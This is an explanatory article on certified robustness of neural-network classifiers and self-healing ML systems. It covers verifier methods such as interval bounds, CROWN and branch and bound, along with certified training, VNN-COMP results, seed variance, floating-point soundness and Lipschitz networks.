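# Self-healing AI systems and the feasibility of provably robust machine-learning models

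## What self-healing and provable robustness mean

A provably robust machine-learning model has a mathematical guarantee that no disturbance of a stated kind can change its output. A self-healing model corrects its own errors or damage without waiting for an engineer. A neural network that does well on ordinary data can fail on slightly different data, and its developers cannot list all such failures in advance. A proof rules out some of these failures beforehand, while self-healing is meant to undo them after they happen.

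Most research on provable robustness concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. In 2013 and 2014, two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently showed that tiny deliberate changes to an input could change the output class. Szegedy's group named the altered inputs adversarial examples. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certified networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large, so ordinary testing can miss them.

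Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In the standard threat model, which *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) uses in its survey of the field, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and may move the input anywhere within a perturbation radius ε. The two most common measures of this change are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one input value, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 lets the attacker shift every pixel at once, each by up to 3% of the brightness range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker under an ℓ2 limit can spread the change over many pixels or concentrate it on a few.

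### Between the attack and the proof

A classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Its true robust accuracy is the share of inputs at which it is both correct and ε-robust. Nobody can check every x′ individually, so researchers use attacks to bound this accuracy from above and verifiers to bound it from below. An attack searches for an x′ that changes the classifier's answer. Finding one proves that f is not ε-robust at x, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no such x′ exists. Most practical verifiers are incomplete, meaning that they sometimes fail to find a proof even when f is ε-robust at x.

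Suppose a model correctly classifies 920 of 1,000 test images. Attacks cause it to misclassify 200 of those, leaving 720, and a verifier proves that no attack can change the classification of 450. Clean accuracy is then 92%, empirical robust accuracy (the share that survives the attacks) is 72%, and certified accuracy (the share proved stable) is 45%. The 450 proved images are all among the 720 that survived, so true robust accuracy is between 45% and 72%. For each of the other 270 survivors, either the classification is stable and the verifier was too weak to prove it, or it is unstable and the attacks were too weak to change it.

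The same ordering holds in published results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and notes that accuracy under attack cannot be lower than certified accuracy. Terminology varies, and Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call the proved share "empirical robust accuracy".

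Their paper also gives a real example of the interval. They took a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and ran two verifiers on it, one fast but loose, the other slow but tighter. The slow verifier alone took 156 minutes and proved 22% of the inputs robust. Running the fast one first, and the slow one only on the remaining inputs, took 72 minutes and proved 36%. Attacks had already shown that at most 48% could be robust. The network was the same throughout, so 14 points of the original 26-point gap came from the slow verifier, which had failed to converge on some inputs. The other 12 points remained unresolved. This is a single network on an easy dataset, but it shows that a low certified figure doesn't necessarily mean the model is fragile.

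Some methods prove stability only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%, so the certified figure at the lower end has a corresponding chance of error. Both ends are measured on a finite test set, so they only estimate accuracy on future inputs.

For a linear classifier, the interval shrinks to a single value, the exact radius. Let the score be 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, with one class for positive scores and the other for negative ones, and take an input whose score is 2. A change (δ₁, δ₂) alters the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, so the attacker needs a change that lowers it by 2. Under the ℓ2 norm, the most damaging change points directly opposite the weight vector and lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance. The radius is therefore 2/5. The change (−0.24, −0.32) has length 0.4 and lands exactly on the boundary, and any shorter change leaves the class the same. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker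 can change both values by the full allowance, which lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit of change, so the radius is only 2/7.

The general rule is to divide the score by the conjugate norm of the weights. For changes measured in the ℓp norm, the conjugate is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own conjugate, and the conjugate of the ℓ∞ norm is the sum of absolute values.

The calculation works because a linear score has the same slope everywhere, whereas the slope of a deep network's score varies with the input. Brau and colleagues plot the scores of a standard image classifier, ResNet-56, around one small photograph. The winning class leads by 10.2 on the photograph itself, but that lead vanishes within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. To certify such a network, a verifier must bound how steeply the scores can change anywhere in the region, and a bound that holds for the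 whole region is usually too pessimistic at the input being certified.

### Robust, certifiable, correct

Robustness is a property of a model, and certifiability is the ability to establish that property by computation. Brau and colleagues stress that a model can have either without the other. A network trained on heavily varied data may be very hard to fool even though no available method can prove it. A linear classifier can be certified exactly, but if its inputs all sit close to the decision boundary, the certified radii are too small to matter.

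Neither property makes an answer right. If the linear model above assigns the wrong class with a score of 2, the certificate of 2/5 still holds, but it guarantees that the model stays wrong throughout the disc. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that because a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, an image that someone has already tampered with may lie well inside the wrong class and also receive a certificate. Their extreme case is a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer with a constant 75% vote and therefore certifies every input.

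Measuring certified accuracy on a test set does catch that case. With ten equally common classes, the constant classifier would score 10%, because only correct answers count. In deployment there are no labels, so users see the certificate without knowing whether the prediction is correct. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is still protection, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop their other precautions. Their objection is to how people interpret certificates, and a sound certificate still holds against the kind of attacker it covers.

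### Where "self-healing" comes from

The term "self-healing" came to machine learning from computer systems and electronics. In October 2001 IBM published a manifesto warning that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to maintain. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described the company's answer, which was systems that manage themselves as the autonomic nervous system manages heart rate. Self-healing was one of four abilities these systems would have. A system would detect a fault, diagnose it from its logs, install a patch and retest. Defence against malicious attack was a separate ability, called self-protection, but later work on neural networks largely dropped that distinction.

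Chip designers wanted the same thing because manufacturing at nanometre scale is imprecise and many chips fall short of their design. Caltech's *Creating Indestructible Self-Healing Circuits* describes a power amplifier with sensors for temperature, current, voltage and power, and a small processor on the same chip that could adjust the amplifier's parts. When the engineers destroyed pieces of it with a laser, it worked around the damage in less than a second. *A Fully-Integrated Self-Healing Power Amplifier*, by Bowers, Sengupta and colleagues, reports measurements of 20 chips, in which healing raised output power by up to 3 decibels, and by up to 4.8 after laser damage. The designers had not needed to list the possible faults, because the chip could measure its own output and search for settings that improved it.

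Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, applied the scheme to neural networks. They use "self-healing" to mean automatically correcting a network's possible errors, with or without detecting them first. They compare robust training to designing a chip for an assumed spread of manufacturing faults, and self-healing to the circuit that makes corrections afterwards.

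Unlike an amplifier, which can measure whether it delivers enough power, a classifier in use cannot measure whether its answer is right, because it does not have the true label. Chen and colleagues therefore drop the part of their control problem that would compare the answer with the label, and instead measure how far the network's internal values lie from those that clean data produce. This distance is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for error.

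In the closed-loop control method, the repair changes only the current input and the activations, which are the values passed between layers. It lasts for one prediction and leaves the weights unchanged.

Other researchers repair the weights. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, address spacecraft and particle accelerators, where radiation flips bits in memory. They train a network so that its weights and activations nearly fit a combination of at most 32 fixed wave patterns, flag the values that deviate from this fit, and reconstruct them from the undamaged ones. In simulations on six regression tasks, with a 5% rise in error allowed, this extended the time between reloads of a clean copy by a median factor of 2.04, against 1.62 for a standard error-correcting memory code. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) presents an error-correcting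 code for the same kind of damage that also covers mistakes in the arithmetic. Such damage has one correct repair, which is to restore the original weights, but the restored network is still as vulnerable to adversarial examples as the original was.

Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, use "self-healing" more broadly to describe a whole deployed system, made up of a model and a mechanism that monitors the model's performance, diagnoses a decline, chooses a change and tests it. Performance often declines because the world has changed and the model has not, in which case there is no earlier state of the model worth restoring.

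### What each would require

For a provably robust model to be of use outside the laboratory, six conditions have to hold together.

1. The specification has to match the harm. A ball of radius ε stands in for "looks the same to a person", and the fit is loose. Rotating an image slightly changes many pixel values a great deal, and Cullen and colleagues note that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover it.

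2. The threat model has to be realistic. Attackers need not respect the defender's choice of norm. By a theorem in the same paper, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r on an input with d values covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels d is 3,072, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of about 0.009, roughly two brightness steps out of 255. Backdoors, which an attacker plants during training, fall outside these certificates altogether.

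3. The radius has to be useful. Current certificates are often small enough to leave room for changes that no person would see. A radius also means little until one knows how far apart genuine inputs of different classes lie.

4. Accuracy has to stay acceptable, or the constant classifier would win.

5. The proof has to be affordable. Exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, which puts it among the problems with no known fast general method. Cheaper verifiers pay for their speed with inputs left unproved.

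6. The implementation has to be faithful. Certificates are theorems about real numbers, and computers round. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, wrote a certifier and proved its code correct with Dafny, a program verifier, which rules out rounding errors in the certification step though some other floating-point problems remain. In the process, as Brau and colleagues relate, they found exploitable flaws in an existing certifier. One demonstration had it declare a model robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, while adversarial examples abounded within that distance.

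A self-healing model must first detect that something has gone wrong. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested how well AI agents can build in that detection. Agents wrote programs for five tasks, along with checks to notice when a program's assumptions stopped holding, and the experimenters then changed the environment. In programs by the coding agent Codex, the checks missed 52% of the resulting failures in the arcade game Seaquest, 64% in a simulated cloud service and 89% in AppWorld, a suite of simulated apps. In a fifth task, the survival game Craftax, they caught all eight failures. Codex could repair most of the unreported failures when it was called back, even without being told what had changed. It fixed all of them in the cloud service and AppWorld, and 69 of 77 in Seaquest, where this test used a second set of changes. The checks missed failures partly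 because Codex didn't know what they were for. Once the instructions explained that only a failed check would call the agent back, misses in new Seaquest programs fell from 69% to 6%. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% or more.

The repair also has to be correct, and the most obvious one may be wrong. Rauba and colleagues imagine a sensor fault that scrambles 80% of the labels in one batch of data. A system that responds to falling performance by retraining on the newest batch would then perform worse than one that did nothing.

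So something has to check the repair before it takes effect. Kephart and Chess had their systems run tests after each upgrade and revert to the old version if the tests failed. The self-healing loop also needs testing. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) reviews designs for self-healing systems and finds none with a method for testing whether the healing works when one failure causes others.

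Last, the loop has to withstand an attacker who knows about it. A correction step that runs on every input is effectively part of the classifier, and Chen and colleagues analyse it this way, as a fixed decision boundary with a wider margin. An attacker can therefore search for inputs that defeat the network and its correction together, and the definition of ε-robustness applies unchanged to the two combined. If the loop retrains the network, whoever supplies the data can also steer the repair. Chen and colleagues fit their monitor on clean data alone, so it can respond to disturbances that nobody foresaw, but this doesn't establish that it can withstand someone who has studied it. Many defences without guarantees have looked strong against known attacks and then failed against better ones, and a self-healing network could fail the same way until someone proves a guarantee for the loop itself.

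## Proofs computed by network verifiers

Certifying a prediction takes a longer calculation for a deep network than for a linear classifier, and a verifier repeats that calculation for every input it certifies. For an input x with predicted class y, the margin over each other class i is the score of y minus the score of i. The prediction is stable if every margin stays positive everywhere within distance ε of x.

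Finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard, so verifiers compute a lower bound on it instead. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one is inconclusive, because either an adversarial example exists or the bound is too loose. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, aims to speed up a verifier of this kind.

### Intervals, lines and splitting

Interval bound propagation is the least computationally intensive way to get a bound. It starts with the interval in which each input value may lie and computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. Each layer first takes weighted sums of its inputs. If the input intervals have midpoints c and half-widths r, the intervals for the sums have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where W is the matrix of weights, |W| holds their absolute values and b is a constant. Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative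 numbers with zero, so any negative endpoint also becomes zero. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

A tiny network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU output lies in [0, 1], and the interval for the sum is [0, 2]. But the function is the absolute value of x, so its maximum is 1. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Splitting the region at x = 0 removes the error. On each half, one ReLU output is always 0 and the other is at most 1, so the bound is 1, the true maximum.

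CROWN, a method from 2018, gets the same answer without splitting. It bounds each ReLU by two straight lines instead of two numbers. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its ReLU lies on or below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and on or above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. CROWN substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the original input, which allows terms to cancel. In the example, ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2, and the x terms cancel when the two right-hand sides are added, leaving 1.

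Linear bounds can still be loose. On the same interval, the function ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 at x = 0 to its maximum of ½ at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Interval bounds give a maximum of 1. Linear bounds give an upper bound of ½ + α + (½ − 2α)x, where α is the slope of the line under the second ReLU. CROWN's usual rule sets α to 0 here, which again gives 1. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slope by gradient ascent. The best slope here is ¼, which lowers the bound to ¾. But if the verifier first splits the interval at x = 0, the function is 0 on the left half, and α = ½ gives the true maximum of ½ on the right half.

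Branch and bound automates the splitting. The verifier bounds the whole region and, if the result is inconclusive, splits the region and bounds each part separately. It discards the parts it can prove safe and splits the rest again. When there are only a few inputs, it can split the input region directly, as in the examples. For images, it usually splits on a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to that neuron as separate cases. β-CROWN refines this method by including these conditions in the bound calculation. Only unstable neurons, whose inputs can take either sign within the region, need splitting, because ReLU is linear for the others. Even so, 40 unstable neurons allow about a trillion combinations, so the search is practical only if good bounds eliminate most of them early.

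A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A single pass of interval bounds or CROWN is incomplete. Branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks, because once the search has fixed the sign of every neuron's input, the network is linear on the remaining piece and linear programming can solve it exactly. In practice, a complete verifier may reach its time limit and leave the question unresolved, as an incomplete one can.

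### Training a network to be provable

Verifiers prove little about ordinarily trained networks, in which many neurons are unstable and the errors build up from layer to layer. Certified training changes the network to make it easier to verify. Ideally, robust training would minimise the worst loss that any change within ε can cause, but finding that loss takes too much computation. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input an attack has found, which may underestimate the true worst case. Certified training uses a loss computed from a verifier's bounds. This loss may be too high, but reducing it lets the verifier prove the network robust on more training examples.

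Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note with some surprise in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best current methods of this kind use interval bounds, the loosest of all. The resulting networks do much worse on clean data than ordinary ones. Part of the reason is that intervals widen with the absolute size of the weights, as the formula for half-widths shows. Training can therefore reduce its loss by shrinking the weights, including those whose effects would have cancelled out. In the absolute-value example, the loss would penalise an output of 2 that the network can never produce. Small weights and stable neurons make a network easier to verify but less able to fit the data.

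Later methods reduce the penalty. The original recipe gradually enlarges ε and shifts weight from the ordinary loss to the certified loss during training. SABR applies interval bounds only to a small box around a point found by an attack. Its loss is no longer a true upper bound, but the final proof is still valid because a verifier checks the trained network over the full region. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the certified and adversarial losses. All these methods have settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, but researchers had usually reported only one setting per method, often tuned by hand.

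Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos instead compared whole trade-off curves. For each method, an automatic search varied all the settings together, including the learning rate, the training schedule and the radius used in training, and kept the settings where neither accuracy could rise without the other falling. To save time, the search scored candidates with a fast incomplete verifier, and the researchers used complete verification only for the final assessment. Earlier papers had under-tuned most methods, and the new settings beat the published results on both accuracies. When every method had the same tuning budget, recent progress looked much smaller than in the original papers, especially at larger radii. No method was best everywhere; SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

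*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that help show how much of the remaining shortfall is due to the verifier. The figures cover six image classifiers that Kaulen trained with recent certified methods on two datasets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The leading complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It settled every case that did not time out, so the certified accuracy plus the share of timeouts is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

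| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Ceiling on true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
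| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

At a radius of 8/255, certified accuracy is within 1.4 points of the ceiling, so a perfect verifier would barely improve it, and any large gain must come from a better network. Timeouts matter more at 2/255. The wide network's certified accuracy is nearly six points lower there, but its ceiling is higher, so it may be the more robust of the two. The six runs together left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided.

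### The verification competition

Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the rules. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and their time limits can total up to six hours. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored zero for no answer, so guessing gained points on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses were right. The best tool on each benchmark received a score of 100, and the others were scored in proportion to their points.

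Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The main track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 instances, and an extended track had nine more benchmarks. The organisers scored the main track twice because of a dispute over rounding. The strict version accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property with no discrepancy when they replayed it, while the tolerant version allowed a discrepancy of one millionth.

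| Place | Tool | Score (strict) | Instances solved (strict) | Wrong answers (strict) | Wrong answers (tolerant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

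α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, has won every year since 2021. In 2025 it solved 95% of the main track and every instance in 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Of the 124 instances it left open, 123 came from just three benchmarks of image classifiers. Under the tolerant scoring it had the top score on all 16.

A verifier can be useful even if it doesn't win a contest overall. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis on neural network verification, found that leading verifiers strongly complement one another. In the 2022 contest, for example, nnenum and a tool called PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other could not. Someone who needs a particular proof may therefore benefit from trying several tools.

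In July 2026 α,β-CROWN won again, among 13 ranked tools. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. Another newcomer, SuperSimple, runs a standard attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if they fail, without using branch and bound. Its author entered it as a baseline to find out which benchmarks had become too easy. It finished ninth, ahead of four more elaborate tools, but the ranking also rewards support for many kinds of network, and some of those four supported far fewer.

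### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

A network's parameter count predicts very little about how hard the network is to verify. These are α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the 2025 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 | 100% |
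| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 | 87.5% |
| CORA image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 | 64.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 62.5% |

VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as a collision-avoidance network, and α,β-CROWN solved every instance for both. But VGG-16 had only 18 instances, which allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. When only one pixel may change, most downstream neurons barely change, so they remain stable and the verifier has few neurons to split. The presence of a 138-million-parameter network in the results is therefore no evidence that verifiers can handle the usual threat model, in which every pixel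 may change, at that scale.

Collision avoidance is easy to verify for another reason. The 45 networks, which advise aircraft how to turn, take only five numbers as input, so a verifier can divide the five-dimensional input region into small pieces. Making this verification fast also took years of work. The original runs lasted from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each.

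The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, have two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of clean images correctly. They are still hard to verify because a transformer multiplies activations together and passes them through softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. A verifier can split a ReLU into two exactly linear pieces, but splitting a curved function only produces smaller curves, so some error remains however often the verifier splits.

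The benchmark's designers removed every image on which an attack with 1,000 random restarts had succeeded, and every image that a CROWN-like method could easily prove stable. The 62.5% figure is therefore a success rate on hard cases, and a random sample of images would give a different figure. On the 75 undecided images, the attack had failed and the best verifier had reached no answer in 100 seconds each. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also left out easy proofs.

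An instance also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property. On the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved only 22 of 180 properties but found counterexamples to 131, so most of the properties it left unproved are false.

ReluSplitter, another benchmark, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. This makes the proof harder without changing any prediction or true radius, so any additional failures are due to the verifier rather than the network. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of this benchmark in 2025, and the runner-up solved 35%.

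### How much depends on the random seed

Training starts from random weights, and the seed that generates them can greatly change certified accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They did the same for frost recognition in a dataset of Mars images, with a threshold of 84%. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

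On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the ten networks had a mean certified share of 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The gap in certified share between the best and worst networks reached 83 points. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. On the Mars images, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

Some of this spread comes from measuring at a single radius. The mean certified share on MNIST fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a network whose typical radius is slightly larger than another's can score far better at 0.007. Reporting each network's typical certified radius would probably make the differences look smaller. Because of the five-minute limit, a low score could also mean that a network is slow to verify rather than fragile.

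Le and Cao compare the spread between seeds with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. The MNIST spread is clearly larger than all these gains. For the Mars networks, the largest standard deviation, 11.8 points, is significantly greater than the second-largest gain, 8.5 points, but not the largest, 9.85. However, Le and Cao used ordinary training, while most of the papers used training designed for provable robustness, which may well reduce the variation between seeds. Until someone repeats the experiment with certified training, the comparison is good evidence that researchers should report several seeds, but weaker evidence that the published gains were luck.

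A certificate applies to one particular set of weights, so variation between seeds doesn't invalidate it. Le and Cao object, however, that training ten networks and keeping the one with the best certified accuracy amounts to tuning on the test set. To check whether a seed that scores well on some images also scores well on others, they split the 100 images into two halves. On MNIST the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so choosing the best seed on one set of images and measuring it on another would have worked well. On the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.31, but this may mean only that 50 images were too few to tell the networks apart. With 50 images per half, chance alone moves a score of around 60% by about seven points, which is as large as most of the differences between the Mars seeds.

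### When a proof is wrong

Proofs usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors add in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

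Rounding can invalidate a proof in two ways. The verifier's own rounding may push a lower bound just above zero when the true minimum is just below it. Or the proof may be right about the idealised network, while rounding makes the deployed one assign some input in the region to another class. Le and Cao cite Jia and Rinard, who in 2021 gave an efficient way to find counterexamples to such false claims and built networks designed to exploit them. Le and Cao also cite a benchmark by Manino and colleagues that targets floating-point errors, on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong. A verifier can guard against its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but they don't extend this claim to graphics processors, which the fastest verifiers rely on.

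The dispute in the 2025 contest arose from the same problem. The organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. On CIFAR-100, NNV proved 190 of 200 instances and had the best strict score. Under the tolerant scoring, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to zero, probably because NNV's developers use a statistical method for larger networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

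For 2026 the organisers changed the rules so that a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted region. A tolerance on the input can enlarge that region and so change the problem, and Ladner and colleagues point out that a proof and a counterexample could then both be right. The organisers compute the output with fixed software. If it falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result can't count against a tool that proved the property. The organisers concede that cases very close to the boundary have no verdict that would hold on every implementation.

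Ordinary programming errors are harder to find, because contests normally expose a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns points. SoundnessBench tests for such errors with networks in which its designers hid counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. In 2025 all 50 of its instances had one, so any claimed proof was false. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and claimed 12 proofs, and CORA found none and claimed 18. The strict scoring awarded points for all 30 false proofs, and only the tolerant scoring penalised them. Kaulen and colleagues later proposed scoring such benchmarks against the known answers.

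Passing one test of this sort is only limited evidence that a verifier is sound. A benchmark called SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and CORA solved all of them correctly in the same contest where it claimed the 18 false proofs. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on SAT ReLU, but for a more obvious reason. It samples many points, searches near the extremes, and reports a property as proved if it finds no counterexample, so its "proofs" are only failed attacks. Its developer calls these results unsound. Under the tolerant scoring, 403 of them on the sentence classifiers counted as wrong.

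A more general remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much smaller, independent program can check. Users would then need to trust only the checker, and it would matter less whether experts or a coding agent wrote the search. Researchers have built early versions, and the contest's organisers say that requiring checkable proofs is a long-term goal. The checker would still have to model the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network.

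## Certificates from Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

Two other families of methods build the guarantee into the classifier, so they need no separate verifier. A Lipschitz network has a known limit on how fast its scores can change, so running it once on an input is enough to certify the answer. Randomized smoothing works with any network, running it on many noisy copies of the input and taking a majority vote. Both work best when the attacker's changes to the input are limited in ℓ2 norm, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls them the leading methods for that norm.

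### The margin divided by the slope

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Under the ℓ2 norm, an input change of length r moves the list of class scores by a length of at most Lr. To change the prediction, the attacker has to close the margin between the top score and the runner-up. The most efficient way is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount a. This closes 2a of the margin and moves the scores by a length of √(a² + a²) = √2·a, so each unit of movement closes √2 of margin. An input change of length r can therefore close at most √2·L·r, and the prediction is stable within a radius of

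margin / (√2·L).

With a margin of 1.5 and L = 1, the radius is about 1.06.

Finding the exact L of a deep network is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an easy upper bound. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the radius for the same margin drops to about 0.001.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

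### Keeping the constant at 1

Designers of Lipschitz networks avoid this problem by giving every layer a constant of 1. They usually do this with orthogonal weight matrices, for which WᵀW is the identity. These matrices rotate or reflect their input and preserve all lengths and distances. The product of the layers' constants stays at 1 regardless of depth, and for the linear layers that product is exact. Using ReLU between layers also keeps the constant at 1, but ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, so it can erase differences that later layers need. Many Lipschitz networks instead sort their values in small groups or take absolute values.

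Training normally pushes weights away from orthogonality. Early networks countered this by adding a penalty to the loss, which pulls the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Most later networks compute the weights from free parameters θ with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a two-by-two matrix, this gives a rotation whose angle is the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ. The layer remains a rotation however training changes θ, but the program has to evaluate the formula for every layer at every training step.

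Fixing L at 1 doesn't make the certificates large. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 divides both L and the margin by 1,000, so the radius stays the same. Once L is fixed, only a larger margin can enlarge the radius. Training with a loss that depends only on whether answers are correct can leave many inputs correctly classified but so close to the boundary that their certificates are near zero.

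The usual remedy is to subtract √2·L·ε from the correct class's score during training, which trains the network to score that class above the others by the margin that a radius of ε requires. With L = 1, the amount subtracted is about 0.2 at ε = 36/255, the standard benchmark radius for these networks, and 1.41 at ε = 1. A later loss, EMMA, adjusts this amount according to which class is the runner-up, and another, from the network BRONet, puts less weight on inputs whose margin is already large.

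A large raw margin does not ensure robustness if L is also large. Brau and colleagues also plotted a Lipschitz network around the photograph on which ResNet-56 had its fragile margin of 10.2. The Lipschitz network's margin, calculated from the formula, was only about 0.34, but its certified radius was 0.24, more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56 changed its answer.

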